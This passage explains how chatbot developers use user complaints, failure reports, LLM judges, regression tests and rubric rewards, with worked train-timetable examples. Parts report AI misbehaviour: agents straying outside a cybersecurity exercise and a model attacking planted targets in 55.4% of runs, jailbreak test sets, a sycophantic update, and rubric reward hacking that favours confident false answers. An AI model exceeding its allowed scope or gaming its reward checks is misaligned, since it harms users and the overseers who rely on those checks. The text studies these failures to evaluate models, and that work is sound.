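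For the second half of the study, the team took 1,000 real complaints from public conversations. Some complaints apply only to the person making them, as when a user asks for a pasta recipe and then says it should be vegan. The team therefore used Gemini 3 Flash to keep only complaints that, if addressed, would improve the answer for anyone who asked the same question. It kept 48% of them, and a person who reviewed 165 of its decisions accepted 86%.

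| Share of issues resolved | Without the complaint | With the complaint |
|---|---|---|
| Planted errors, Gemini 3 Flash | 86.3% | 95.6% |
| Planted errors, Qwen3-8B | 42.7% | 77.9% |
| Real conversations, Gemini 3 Flash | 70% | 89% |
| Real conversations, Qwen3-8B | 26% | 53% |

For Qwen3-8B on planted errors, the paper's tables give 49.2% and 80.8% instead, but the gain is large either way. Gemini 3 Flash's 86.3% without a complaint may be slightly inflated, since it planted the errors itself and may have recognised them more easily.

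Vague complaints helped less. In a smaller test, complaints that named the problem but not the solution raised the share of cases resolved by about six percentage points for Gemini and 17 for Qwen, compared with no complaint. Complaints consisting only of "Wrong" or "Nope" raised it by about three and 10 points. This fits the five-part list, in which an error pointed out with a correction carries the most information.

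### When the judge prefers the uncorrected answer

Most studies of feedback show a judge two answers and ask which is better, not whether a revision dealt with a particular complaint. Don-Yehiya and colleagues also ran this kind of comparison, again with Gemini 3.1 Pro as the judge, but this time they hid the complaint from it. They were most interested in cases where, according to the earlier check, only the revision made with the complaint had resolved the issue. A good judge should nearly always choose that revision. In real conversations, Gemini 3.1 Pro chose it in just 34% of 215 cases for Gemini 3 Flash's revisions and 54% of 274 cases for Qwen's.

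If those figures are right, using an LLM judge would often lose the benefit of listening to users. But the figures depend on the earlier check having correctly identified which revisions solved the problem. That check is biased, because the model doing it reads the complaint and looks for signs that the revision followed it, and a revision written to satisfy the complaint will usually show them. The bias hardly matters with planted errors, since the complaint is correct by design, and the model's verdicts agreed well with people's (a kappa of 0.81).

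In real conversations, a complaint can be vague or mistaken. If a user insists that a correct date is wrong, changing the date resolves the complaint but makes the answer worse. Agreement between the model and people on 63 real cases was low (kappa = 0.24), so some of the 215 answers that the judge was supposed to prefer were probably no better than the alternatives.

Another comparison in the paper's data points the same way. This table shows how often the judge chose the revision made with the complaint, first over all cases and then over those where only that revision had supposedly resolved the issue:

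| Revisions | All cases | Only the complaint version resolved it |
|---|---|---|
| Planted errors, Gemini 3 Flash | 27.2% | 54.6% |
| Planted errors, Qwen3-8B | 51.2% | 80.8% |
| Real conversations, Gemini 3 Flash | 32.5% | 34.0% |
| Real conversations, Qwen3-8B | 35.0% | 54.0% |

Narrowing the set to the clear cases doubled the judge's preference for Gemini's corrected revision when the errors were planted, but barely changed it in real conversations. Either the judge can hardly detect real corrections, or the narrower set doesn't contain a much higher share of them than the full set. The low kappa makes the second explanation hard to rule out, and nobody has checked the judge's choices by hand. The team tried a small human comparison but found it too difficult because the answers were long and covered too many subjects.

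The planted errors are therefore the better evidence, and the judge still failed to choose Gemini's corrected answer in 45% of those 205 cases. It could recognise the errors, since it chose an undamaged answer over its damaged copy 97% to 99% of the time. But those two texts differed in only one detail, while two full revisions differ in many places. Revisions made without a complaint contained more changes to style and fewer to content, and the judge apparently gave a tidier layout more weight than an error such as a reversed condition.

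Don-Yehiya and colleagues' second explanation is that a model judges badly where it also revises badly. They tested this by having Gemini 3 Flash judge Qwen's revisions. Gemini chose the corrected answer 88% of the time on requests where it could fix the error unaided, but 72% of the time where it needed the complaint. Qwen3-8B did worse as a judge of its own revisions (68%) than the much stronger Gemini 3.1 Pro did (81%). In a small trial with revisions from a third model, GPT-OSS-20B, the judge was right 95% of the time. The title's claim that LLMs cannot detect this signal is therefore too strong, because a judge much stronger than the model it is judging often can.

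*LiveBench* (2024) had LLM judges grade hard mathematics and logic problems without the answers, and they made far too many errors to be useful. Giving the judge the right answer doesn't always solve the problem. *Judging Against the Reference* (2026) gave judges reference answers that contradicted what they had learned in training, and the judges often ignored the reference. A judge that learned the same error as the chatbot might reject a user's correction in the same way.

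A more specific question may help more. *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (2026) had judges rate explanations of why a system had turned down someone's request. When asked whether the stated reasons were true, GPT-6 Luna gave 84% of explanations a 4 or 5 out of 5. It rated a useful explanation above a useless one only 62% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. When asked whether changing the facts named in the explanation would get the request approved, it rated the useful one higher 97% of the time. Another judge, Qwen3.8-27B, improved only from 56% to 67%. For the damaged database command, the equivalent question would be "Which accounts does this delete?" instead of "Which answer is better?"

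### Meta's training on user conversations

In *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025) went further than revising single answers and trained a chatbot at Meta on users' conversations. They first had GPT-4o sort the user messages in WildChat into five types. About 27% were opening requests, 40% were new requests, 27% were further attempts at an earlier request that included feedback, 5% were further attempts that added nothing new, and 1% were praise. After the fifth turn, 83% of messages were further attempts with feedback.

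This category is broad. One user in it complained about an essay's length by writing "i said 2000 + word". Another asked about hoods in a fictional world, then asked how its different social classes saw them. That follow-up looks more like curiosity than a complaint about the first answer.

The main training method, which they call user-guided rewrites, has five steps:

1. Find a message in which the user tries again with feedback.
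2. Have the chatbot rewrite its previous answer to take that message into account.
3. Summarise the user's preferences from their past conversations in up to five points, which the team calls a persona.
4. Discard the rewrite if a reward model that has read the persona scores it below the original. Further filters remove pairs that seem to come from unclear requests.
5. Train the chatbot to prefer the rewrite to the original when it sees the request and the persona.

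The last step uses direct preference optimization. For each pair, it compares how the probabilities of the two answers have changed since training began:

gap = β × [ln(change for the rewrite) − ln(change for the original)]

Each "change" is the answer's probability now divided by its probability at the start, and β sets how much a given change counts. The gap replaces the difference in rewards in the Bradley-Terry formula, and the penalty is again minus the logarithm of the resulting probability. At the start both changes are 1, so the gap is 0 and the penalty is 0.69. Suppose β is 0.1 and training has made the rewrite 100 times as likely and the original a hundredth as likely. The gap is then 0.1 × (4.61 + 4.61) = 0.92, and the penalty falls to 0.34. Small changes to each word's probability can produce a hundredfold change in a long answer's probability, which is the product of hundreds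 of word probabilities.

Most requests get no complaint, so a second method handles them. The chatbot writes 64 answers to a request, a reward model scores them with the persona as input, and the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring answers become a training pair. This trains the chatbot on what the user seems to like in general.

The researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B with both methods. For a test based on real users, they held back the last five conversations of 100 people. OpenAI's o3 model then predicted whether each user would prefer the trained chatbot's answer to the one ChatGPT had originally given. AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard are standard tests that don't involve particular users:

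| Training | Real users' conversations | AlpacaEval, adjusted for length | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32.5 | 20.9 | 21.3 |
| Rewriting from scratch | 46.3 | 34.7 | 50.0 |
| Rewriting with the user's feedback | 52.0 | 35.2 | 51.2 |
| Ranking 64 answers, no persona | 47.9 | 77.0 | 64.4 |
| Ranking 64 answers, with persona | 51.3 | 77.9 | 64.3 |

The feedback added 5.7 points on real users' conversations, but about one point or less on the standard tests (second row versus third). The test on real users probably favours the method, because the judge summarised each user's preferences with the same prompt the team used in training.

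Ten people also judged the answers in 50 cases each, and they preferred the feedback-trained model to the untrained Llama 73% of the time. They didn't compare it with the model trained on rewrites from scratch, so this shows that the whole procedure helped but not whether the feedback did.

The filters mattered more than the rewriting. Training on users' feedback raised the score on real users' conversations by 23.4 points with the filters, but by only 2.5 without them. Jin and colleagues blame the smaller gain on poor requests, harmful feedback and complaints that contradict what the user said earlier. They also introduced some noise themselves by replacing ChatGPT's answers in the transcripts with new ones from Llama, so a user's complaint might refer to a fault that the new answer didn't have.

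The team also reported that the average score on four reasoning tests rose from 26.5% to 31.8%, but no real users took part in that training. Instead, a program wrote comments such as "Step 3 seems incomplete or has an error" on 10,000 faulty solutions to mathematics problems. Human raters had already marked the wrong steps in these solutions, so the comments identified the first wrong step more reliably than most real users can.

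### What the three studies show together

The tests with planted errors show fairly clearly that a correct complaint helps a model repair the answer it refers to. It is much less clear whether complaints also improve answers to later requests. Liu and colleagues found gains on short questions and losses on detailed ones. Jin and colleagues found gains, but mostly on their own test and only after heavy filtering. Don-Yehiya and colleagues didn't train a model.

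Part of the disagreement may come from what each team compared. In Liu and colleagues' experiment, GPT-4o-mini received the complaint together with the old answer, which in over half of the LMSYS conversations came from Vicuna-13B, a much weaker model. When GPT-4o-mini answered from scratch, it had no weak draft that could make its answer worse. In the study of planted errors, both revisions started from the same faulty answer, and at Meta the old answers and the rewrites came from the same model. Feedback did better in both of these comparisons than in Liu and colleagues' experiment. Repeating that experiment with the old answer shown in both conditions would test this explanation with little extra work.

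All three studies also used an automatic judge at a key step. If judges miss real corrections, Meta's filter, which discards rewrites with a low reward, may have discarded some of the best ones. Judge error could also partly explain why the reward model gave low scores to answers that used complaints. It is a poor explanation for Mistral's 24-point loss on WildBench, where the model was answering new requests and there was no complaint for the judge to miss. None of the teams had people check whether a chatbot trained on complaints makes fewer of the mistakes users complained about.

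Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, removed the judge from training altogether. Their method asks how the chatbot's own probabilities change once it has seen the user's next message:

signal for a word = ln(probability with the message / probability without it)

In one example, a user asks for YES or NO only, gets "YES, water is wet" and objects. Suppose the objection lowers the probability of continuing after "YES" from 60% to 6%. The signal is then ln(0.06/0.60) = ln(0.1) ≈ −2.3, so training makes the chatbot less likely to continue, even before anyone objects. Training on 14,000 WildChat conversations in this way raised Qwen3-8B's score from 49.3 to 51.9 on AlpacaEval and from 83.9 to 85.0 on IFEval, a test of following instructions. The smaller Qwen3-4B gained 8.2 points on AlpacaEval but lost 1.2 on Arena-Hard's difficult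 prompts. The gains are modest, and a chatbot that gives in to mistaken complaints would presumably learn to make the same mistakes unprompted.

This method also treats the whole message as one lesson, although a single message can correct a fact, express a personal taste and ask for something new. In *Different Feedback, Different Updates*, Li, Pan and colleagues (2026) have the model split each message into parts and compare each part with the original request. If a part asks for something that every fully satisfactory answer to that request would have to do, such as get a fact right or stay within a length limit the user had set, the chatbot learns to do it by default. If only some satisfactory answers would do it, such as use an analogy from the kitchen, a separate component learns when to suggest it. Their method ignores anything else, such as an unrelated request for a poem.

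Under this rule, the vegan recipe wouldn't change how the chatbot answers everyone who asks about pasta. But the model being trained also does the sorting. If it has wrongly learned that the weekday trains run on Sundays, the error that led to its wrong answer could also lead it to dismiss the traveller's correction.

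## Turning failure reports into test cases

A failure report is a user's account of a particular bad answer, with enough detail for someone else to examine it. Many complaints lack that detail. A correction in a chat can repair one answer, but a developer who receives a failure report can turn the bad answer into a test and run it on every later model.

Suppose the traveller who needed to reach Leeds by nine on Sunday never noticed that the chatbot had listed weekday trains. They turn up for the 7:12, find the station empty, and write to the company: "Your chatbot gave me the wrong train!!!" The complaint is fair, but it is too vague to turn into a test.

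### What a useful report contains

| Detail | The traveller's report |
|---|---|
| The whole conversation, word for word | The request for Sunday is two messages before the answer |
| The model, date, settings and tools | The default model, on a Thursday, with web search switched off |
| What was wrong | The 7:12 doesn't run on Sundays |
| How the user knows | The train company's timetable |
| What a good answer would have done | Named a Sunday train, or explained that none arrives by nine |
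| What happened as a result | The traveller missed a christening |

The developer's software can fill in the first two rows if the user agrees to share the chat. Users shouldn't have to know which model they were talking to, and they often can't find out everything that shaped the answer. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.5 Instant* (2026), a release post, describes a model that draws on past chats, files and a connected Gmail account. Users can see some of the context behind a personalised answer but, according to the post, may not see all of it. Two people who type the same question can therefore get different answers without knowing why.

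The settings matter for the same reason they matter in published test results. *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (Forlini, 2026) cites Vincent Sunn Chen of Snorkel AI, who explains that a score depends on the exact model version, the time and computing power the model may use, the software around it and the grading method. All of these except the grading method also affect a single bad answer.

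### Confirming the failure

Before engineers read the traveller's chat, someone has to remove the personal data, which includes the niece's name, the traveller's village and the fact that their house will be empty all Sunday. But blanking out the village would ruin the test, because a chatbot can't look up a train from "[station]". A better replacement is another station with an early train on weekdays and none on Sundays.

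Carelessly removing identifying details can also make a model look worse than it is. For the *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), a safety report published with the model, OpenAI removed identifying details from ordinary ChatGPT conversations and had GPT-5.5 write new replies. The results suggested that GPT-5.5 fabricated facts more often than GPT-5.4. OpenAI suspects that the removal caused some false alarms, perhaps because a detail the user supplied looks invented once it is missing from their message.

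Next, the developer tries to reproduce the failure with the same model and settings, replacing "this Sunday" with a date. One attempt isn't enough, because a chatbot can answer the same question differently each time. If the failure occurs in 20% of runs, there is about a 33% chance (0.8^5) that five attempts will all miss it, and about a 1% chance that twenty will.

The developer then checks the complaint against the timetable, which shows that the chatbot's answer would be wrong for anyone who asked. A complaint that the reply was too chatty couldn't be checked this way. Don-Yehiya and colleagues kept only about half of real in-chat complaints because the rest would not have improved the answer for everybody, so a developer should expect many reports about taste.

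### Reports that depend on who is asking

In *From Feelings to Metrics*, Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues (2026) studied how people test chatbots informally, which they call vibe-testing. They surveyed 51 volunteers, of whom 82% had tested models with their own prompts or tasks. The most common criteria for judging an answer were correctness (92%), clarity (59%) and fit with the person's workflow (41%). Most (86%) said a model had at some point felt significantly different from what its benchmark scores suggested.

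The volunteers came from social media. About half were experts in AI or machine learning, and only 6%, or about three people, were non-technical. Someone who uses a chatbot for recipes and letters might well have different priorities.

The researchers also collected 40 public comparisons of models from blogs, forums, news sites and YouTube. Each had to name the models, describe at least one actual test and give an opinion about the result, which is not far from the minimum for a failure report. Language models extracted the individual tests and the researchers checked them by hand. People varied what they asked in several ways:

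- the type and difficulty of the task, and its real-world setting
- the kind of person the answer was for
- how much the prompt left unsaid, how strict its constraints were and whether it came with reference material.

They judged the answers on correctness, clarity, tone and workflow fit. They also considered whether they felt in control, how tiring the answers were to read, how the model handled ambiguity, whether it was reliable and trustworthy, and how human it seemed.

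To see whether these differences matter, Itzhak and colleagues invented four users of a coding assistant, from a beginner to an advanced developer. A language model rewrote standard programming problems as each user might ask them. LLM judges compared two models' answers from each user's point of view. If only one answer worked, it won. Otherwise the winner depended on criteria such as clarity and tone, weighted by how much the user cared about each.

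These are GPT-5.1's win rates against GPT-OSS-20B, a much smaller model, and against the older GPT-4o:

| Imagined user | GPT-OSS-20B, original prompts | GPT-OSS-20B, personalised | GPT-4o, original prompts | GPT-4o, personalised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beginner | 3% | 77% | 9% | 94% |
| Intermediate | 1% | 55% | 16% | 77% |
| Researcher | 8% | 43% | 63% | 97% |
| Advanced | 91% | 58% | 88% | 82% |

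The original prompts were the same for all four users, so only the judging criteria varied within those columns. That alone moved GPT-5.1's win rate from 1% to 91%. The researchers noticed that GPT-5.1 tended to give short solutions, while GPT-OSS-20B explained things like a tutor, which the imagined beginner preferred. When the prompt made it clear that a beginner was asking, GPT-5.1 won most of the comparisons.

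Neutral rewording hardly changed the results, so the change probably came from the added information about the user. The effect also depended on which models were compared. Personalised prompts turned a roughly even contest between Gemini 3 Pro and the small Gemma 3 4B into a clear win for Gemini with three of the four users, but made much less difference between two sizes of Qwen3.

The weak point is the LLM judging, which six graduate students checked on 32 comparisons. They agreed well with the LLM judges on the 24 with original prompts (kappa 0.78). But the researchers had chosen shorter comparisons on which at least two LLM judges already agreed, so these were probably easy cases. Agreement was lower on the eight personalised comparisons, and the study calls that result inconclusive. The reversals in the table may therefore partly reflect the LLM judges' preferences, and nobody has shown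 that real beginners would reverse their choices in the same way.

A developer should keep some reports that reflect personal taste. A complaint that the chatbot is "too chatty" can become a test for users who have asked for short answers, but it shouldn't become a test of how the chatbot answers everyone.

### Writing the test and keeping it current

Once the developer has confirmed the error the traveller reported, they need to classify it. If the 7:12 runs only on weekdays, the chatbot ignored a condition in the request. If there has never been a 7:12, it invented a fact. If there was one until last May, its information was out of date. In all three cases the traveller would wait for a train that doesn't come, but each type of error needs a different test.

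A user's explanation of a failure isn't enough to determine its type. In *AI Hallucination from Students' Perspective* (2026), 58 students described false answers they had encountered. In about 4% of their comments, they blamed the prompt, for instance for being too long or not specific enough. The traveller might also blame themselves for not repeating "Sunday" in their last message, although the chatbot should have remembered it.

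The developer then writes variants. For an ignored condition, these might ask about a bank holiday, a different pair of cities or a train that takes bicycles. Some should ask about an ordinary Tuesday, because a chatbot that always says "there are no early trains" would pass every Sunday test. Someone also has to check that each variant still tests the same thing. Itzhak and colleagues inspected 20 cases in which GPT-5.1 or Gemini 3 Pro had solved only one of two forms of a programming problem, and found that the rewrite had not changed the task in any of them.

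A pass criterion for the traveller's question could be that the answer names a train that the Sunday timetable shows arriving in Leeds by 9:00, or says that there isn't one. A polite apology or good grammar isn't enough to pass. Because answers vary between runs, the developer might require 19 passes out of 20.

Grading criteria can also be wrong. In one of OpenAI's tests for hateful content, GPT-5.5 scored 0.868, down from GPT-5.4's 0.943. OpenAI traced the drop to requests to translate hateful text, which its policies allow. Reading a few dozen failed answers is a quick way to catch this sort of mistake before anyone retrains a model unnecessarily.

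The finished test joins a regression set, a collection of past failures that the developer reruns on each new version to see whether any have returned. Without one, favourable numbers can outweigh a report, as they outweighed testers' misgivings before OpenAI's sycophantic update in 2025. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the company handles reported jailbreaks similarly, reproducing each one, working on a fix and testing again.

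A test eventually stops being useful. Its correct answer may change, as when a timetable is revised or when South Africa got a new president in 2018. Or models may pass because the test conversation, or a very similar one, was in their training data. The developer can check for this by writing new variants of the tests and comparing pass rates. A model that passes 98% of the old tests but only 70% of equally hard new ones has probably memorised some of the old ones, so the old tests should no longer count toward its score.

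Keeping some tests out of training from the start also helps. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports results on a fixed set of jailbreaks, half of them from an attacking model that OpenAI hadn't used to generate training data. Another test grew out of the July 2026 break-in at the AI company Hugging Face, when OpenAI's agents strayed outside a cybersecurity exercise. It places tempting targets next to a very hard task, and OpenAI says it built no training exercises specifically for this test. GPT-5.6 Sol attacked the planted targets in 55.4% of runs at its highest effort setting, and Astra never did. OpenAI cautions that this result doesn't prove Astra would respect every limit elsewhere.

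### OpenAI's tests on flagged conversations

OpenAI also reuses ordinary users' reports of factual errors. It takes ChatGPT conversations that users of earlier models flagged as containing such errors, removes identifying details and checks how newer models answer. eWeek's *GPT-5.3 Instant Arrives* gives the results for the first model in this table, and OpenAI's own publications give the rest:

| New model | Compared with | Result on flagged conversations |
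|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3 Instant | Earlier models | 22.5% fewer hallucinations with web access, 9.6% fewer without |
| GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.4 | Claims 23% more likely to be correct, 3% fewer responses with an error |
| GPT-5.5 Instant | GPT-5.3 Instant | 37.3% fewer inaccurate claims |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-5.5 | Slightly fewer errors, and the flagged error returned significantly less often |
| GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol | Substantially fewer errors, and the flagged error returned significantly less often |

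OpenAI's *GPT‑5.3 Instant* (2026) says that the update also reflects user feedback on tone, relevance and conversational flow, which benchmarks don't always capture, but the flagged conversations cover only factual accuracy.

GPT-5.5's two figures are consistent because, as OpenAI explains, the model makes more claims per response than GPT-5.4. Suppose an old answer makes 10 claims, each with an independent 10% chance of being wrong. The chance of at least one error is 1 − 0.9^10, or 65%. If "23% more likely to be correct" means 23% fewer wrong claims, each claim's risk falls to 7.7%, and the chance of an error in 10 claims falls to 55%. With 12 or 13 claims, it rises to about 63%, a relative drop of only 3% from the original 65%. Whether that is an improvement depends on whether the user wanted the extra claims.

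The same arithmetic can make a model look more accurate because it writes less. OpenAI describes GPT-5.5 Instant's answers as shorter than its predecessor's. If the 37.3% reduction is in the number of wrong claims, some of it may come from the model making fewer claims.

### Comparing models on an older model's failures

The larger problem is that these conversations were chosen because an older model failed on them. If an older and a newer model each get 10 out of 100 questions wrong, with five of those in common, they are equally accurate. But on a test built from the older model's 10 failures, the older model gets all 10 wrong and the newer one only five. The newer model appears to make half as many errors, although it is no better. A test built from the newer model's failures would favour the older model by just as much.

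Luck can exaggerate the difference further. If the older model got a question wrong only by chance, it might answer correctly on a second try, so the developer should rerun both models instead of counting the original answer as the older model's result. OpenAI's system cards say that their comparison figures come from the latest versions of earlier models, so the company appears to rerun them. Rerunning doesn't help with errors that the older model makes every time.

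OpenAI acknowledges the same problem with its fixed set of jailbreaks. The Astra card says lower refusal rates for GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol are expected, because OpenAI generated the prompts to defeat earlier models.

How much this affects the factual results depends on which models produced the conversations users flagged. The Astra card describes them only as "prior models". If they were all older than GPT-5.6 Sol, none of the failures came from Sol or Astra, and comparing the two is reasonably fair. Sol might still share more mistakes than Astra does with the older models most closely related to it. If many of the conversations came from Sol, the comparison favours Astra.

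The cards measure both whether a new answer contains any error and whether it repeats the error the user flagged. The second measure is the right way to check whether the traveller's problem has gone away, but it is poor evidence of general accuracy, since a chatbot might stop recommending the 7:12 and invent a 7:40. GPT-5.6 Sol repeated flagged errors significantly less often than GPT-5.5 but made only slightly fewer errors overall, so it seems to have replaced a fair number of old mistakes with new ones.

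One advantage of a flagged set is that developers can find errors quickly. If one ordinary answer in 1,000 contains a serious error, a random sample of 2,000 answers will contain about two. If the rate in flagged conversations is 30%, 2,000 answers from them will contain about 600, and the developer can see much more easily which model makes fewer. The developer can't treat 30% as the rate in everyday use, and OpenAI warns readers against doing so in its cards.

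To estimate how often failures occur in everyday use, OpenAI uses a method it calls deployment simulation. It samples ordinary conversations from users who allow it to use their data, has the new model rewrite the final reply, and labels the results automatically. For GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, it predicted that about 8.6 out of every 100,000 replies would break the harassment policy. To check the method, OpenAI also simulated GPT-5.5 and compared the results with what that model had done in actual use. For disallowed content, the typical estimate was off by a factor of 1.2.

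GPT-5.5's apparent rise in fabricated facts came from an early version of this method. GPT-5.5 therefore looked better than GPT-5.4 on flagged conversations and possibly worse on ordinary ones. The false alarms may explain the worse result, but a developer who ran only the flagged test would have had no reason to investigate it.

Readers also need to know how large a test is. Forlini found that Astra's published hallucination rate went from 4.2% to 2% on the day of its launch and was back at 4.2% by the next day. GPT-5.6 Sol's went from 12.2% to 9.4% and back. OpenAI said that most evaluations vary by a few percentage points with the exact version and run. It isn't clear whether these rates came from flagged conversations. Two Stanford researchers, Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, pointed out that the system card doesn't give the number of test items. If there were 500, 4.2% would be 21 errors,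 and the true rate could plausibly be from about 3% to 6%.

### Errors that nobody reports

People report the errors they notice, so failure reports miss fluent errors that users believe. The traveller complained because the station was empty. If the chatbot had instead given them the wrong date for the building of Leeds Town Hall, they might have repeated it at the christening and never found out.

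App reviews seem to show this pattern. *Playing Games with My Heart* (2026) searched reviews of five AI companion apps for various problems and most often found performance faults such as crashes and freezes, which users can recognize without checking a source. In *What Users Value and Critique* (2025), the largest groups of complaints about AI-powered apps concerned scanners, access and pricing, and how well the AI understood people.

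*Understanding the Challenges and Opportunities of Generative AI Apps* (2025) found that 80% of reviews discussing the AI's performance were positive and about 18% reported limitations. These limitations included inaccurate answers, poor memory, inconsistent behaviour and slow replies. Reviews may undercount inaccurate answers, because a reviewer who believed a false answer may well have left five stars.

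In *GPT-5 Is Making Huge Factual Errors, Users Say*, Al-Sibai quotes a user who had caught the chatbot making mistakes and wondered how often they had accepted wrong information without checking.

A rough calculation shows how far reports can mislead. Suppose a chatbot gives 10,000 wrong answers in a week, of which 2,000 are obvious, like code that won't run, and 8,000 are believable. Users notice half of the obvious errors and 2% of the believable ones, and report a tenth of what they notice:

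| Type of error | Wrong answers | Noticed | Reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obvious | 2,000 | 1,000 | 100 |
| Believable | 8,000 | 160 | 16 |

Obvious errors make up 20% of all errors but 86% of the reports. If the developer fixed them all, reports would fall by 86% but errors by only 20%. Reports would also fall if the chatbot's errors sounded more convincing.

Collecting more reports doesn't solve this, because they would have the same bias. The developer needs experts to check a random sample of answers, including ones nobody complained about, to find what share of each type of error users reported. In this example, users reported 5% of the obvious errors and 0.2% of the believable ones, so each report of an obvious error represents about 20 wrong answers, and each report of a believable one about 500. The developer should probably turn the reports of believable errors into tests first,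 even though there are far fewer of them.

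## Scoring an answer criterion by criterion with a rubric

The traveller going to Leeds wants the correct train and its arrival time, and probably doesn't want a long history of the railway. A rubric can cover all this, unlike a single pass criterion, because it scores each criterion separately. The three draft questions about a chatbot's claimed experience would make a short rubric. Developers also use rubrics as training rewards, which can teach a model to exploit the rubrics' flaws.

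### How a rubric becomes a number

Experts can write a rubric by hand, but training needs thousands of them, so a language model usually does the writing. For writing tasks, Zhao, Zu and colleagues (2026), in *Writer-R1*, split the job into steps:

1. The model proposes 15 to 20 criteria for a request, at least half of them specific to it.
2. It merges the ones that overlap and keeps five to eight.
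3. For each criterion, it describes what an answer at each score level looks like, from clear failure to full success.

Merging matters because a duplicated criterion counts twice, and an answer gets no credit for meeting a criterion that was left out. On a writing test scored from 0 to 1, a small model trained with these rubrics scored 0.097 higher than one trained with rubrics written in a single step.

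An LLM judge then scores the answer. *Autorubric* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026), an open-source toolkit, uses a separate query for each criterion so that the verdict on one doesn't influence the next. GPT-4's accuracy ratings improved when Wu and Aji asked for them separately, but separate queries may matter less when criteria are concrete. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) compared one query per rubric with one per criterion on medical answers and found that agreement with experts changed by less than 1.5 percentage points.

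The last step is addition. In the general form given by Shan and Shao (2026), in *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*,

reward = sum of (weight × criterion score)

Dividing by the total weight puts the reward on a scale from 0 to 1. Developers differ on how to count faults. Autorubric subtracts points when an answer has a fault, whereas Mahmoud and colleagues award points when it doesn't. They tried both methods on the same model's answers to HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with rubrics written by physicians. Subtracting points gave a score of 0.21, and awarding them gave 0.47. The versions of the model ranked in the same order under both methods, but readers need to know the scoring rule to interpret a rubric score.

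Most of the studies below train with group relative policy optimization (GRPO). The chatbot writes several answers to the same request, and each answer gets an advantage:

advantage = (reward − group average) / spread of rewards in the group

Training favours the answers with a positive advantage. Only the comparison within the group matters, so a rubric has to rank the answers correctly.

### When a false answer scores higher

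Suppose that, on a Sunday, no train reaches Leeds before 9:25. The chatbot writes two answers:

- Warm and false: "You'll be there in plenty of time! The 7:12 gets in at 8:40. Would you like some ideas for a christening present?"
- Plain and true: "No Sunday train reaches Leeds by nine. The first arrives at 9:25."

| Criterion | Weight | Warm and false | Plain and true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facts | 3 | 0 | 3 |
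| Completeness | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Fitting tone | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Engaging follow-up | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Clean language | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 10 | 7 | 6 |

The false answer wins 7 to 6, although facts have the largest weight and the judge made no mistake. If these were the only two answers in the group, training would push the chatbot toward giving cheerful answers about trains that don't exist.

A fact-check gate sets the whole reward to zero when an answer fails the fact check. This reverses the ranking, because the false answer gets 0 and the true one keeps its 6. Raising the weight of facts to 5 would also work here, giving the false answer 7 points and the true one 8, but a curt true answer could still lose. Facts would have to outweigh the other four criteria combined to rule that out.

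Both remedies can miss a vague answer. "Have a lovely christening! The station website has all the Sunday times. Shall I help with the card?" contains nothing false. If the facts criterion only requires an answer to be free of errors, this reply gets 8 points and scores higher than the true answer, even with a gate. The criterion should therefore require the answer to name a suitable train or state that there isn't one. The vague reply then gets at most 5 points.

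### What the gate costs when the fact check is wrong

A gate increases the reward lost when the fact checker wrongly fails a true answer. For the plain true answer, the reward drops from 6 to 3 without a gate and from 6 to 0 with one. If the checker wrongly passes the false answer, it gets full marks with or without a gate.

Rao and Callison-Burch's results show how often this might happen. They had Gemini 3 Flash check 100 invented chatbot conversations. It failed two of the 72 accurate answers and passed 11 of the 28 inaccurate ones. At those rates, the two answers about trains would average:

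| | Without a gate | With a gate |
|---|---|---|
| Warm and false | 8.2 | 3.9 |
| Plain and true | 5.9 | 5.8 |

On average, the gate is well worth having even with a lenient checker, but it would stop working if the checker passed more than about 58% of the false answers. The error rates are rough, because a language model wrote the conversations and their labels, and a second round of labelling agreed with the first only moderately on factual accuracy (kappa 0.62).

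Averages also don't show how the checker's mistakes affect training. A gate raises the reward for getting a false answer past the checker from 3 points to the full 10, so the chatbot has far more to gain from errors the checker tends to miss.

The checker's mistakes also penalise long answers. If it wrongly flags 1% of true claims, an answer with 20 true claims has an 18% chance of getting zero. Training would then favour shorter answers, which suit a question about trains better than one about a medicine's side effects.

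On hard questions, a gate can leave the chatbot nothing to learn from. If it gets a question right one time in ten, about 43% of groups of eight answers contain no correct one. All eight answers in such a group get zero, so they have the same advantage. Zhao and colleagues skip groups with identical rewards for this reason.

### Rubrics as Rewards

Much of this work starts from *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025). The team, at the data company Scale AI, wanted to train models on questions whose answers a program can't check. They used about 20,000 medical and 20,000 science questions. For each question, GPT-4o or o3-mini read a reference answer and wrote a rubric of 7 to 20 criteria, each labelled essential (weight 1.0), important (0.7), optional (0.3) or pitfall (0.9). Pitfalls were phrased positively, so an answer earned the 0.9 by avoiding the error.

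These weights allow the same problem as the train example. Four optional extras add up to 1.2, more than one essential fact.

Gunjal and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small model, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. In one version, the judge checked each criterion and a program added up the weights. In another, the judge read the whole rubric and gave a single rating from 1 to 10. The single rating did better overall, and they concede that fixed weights can be brittle. But a single rating again doesn't show how much accuracy counted.

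In a smaller experiment, they trained on 3,500 HealthBench questions and tested on 1,000 others. All the rubric versions in this table used the single rating:

| What the judge had when giving its rating | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Only the question and the answer | 23.9% |
| A reference answer | 31.7% |
| A rubric written by a model without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| A rubric written by a model with a reference answer | 35.9% |
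| A rubric written by people | 34.8% |

Most of the improvement over a bare rating came with the reference answer. A rubric written without a reference answer added only 0.3 points to the score from showing the judge the reference, although the paper calls this difference significant. Generic criteria, such as whether the answer is concise, did worse than criteria written for each question.

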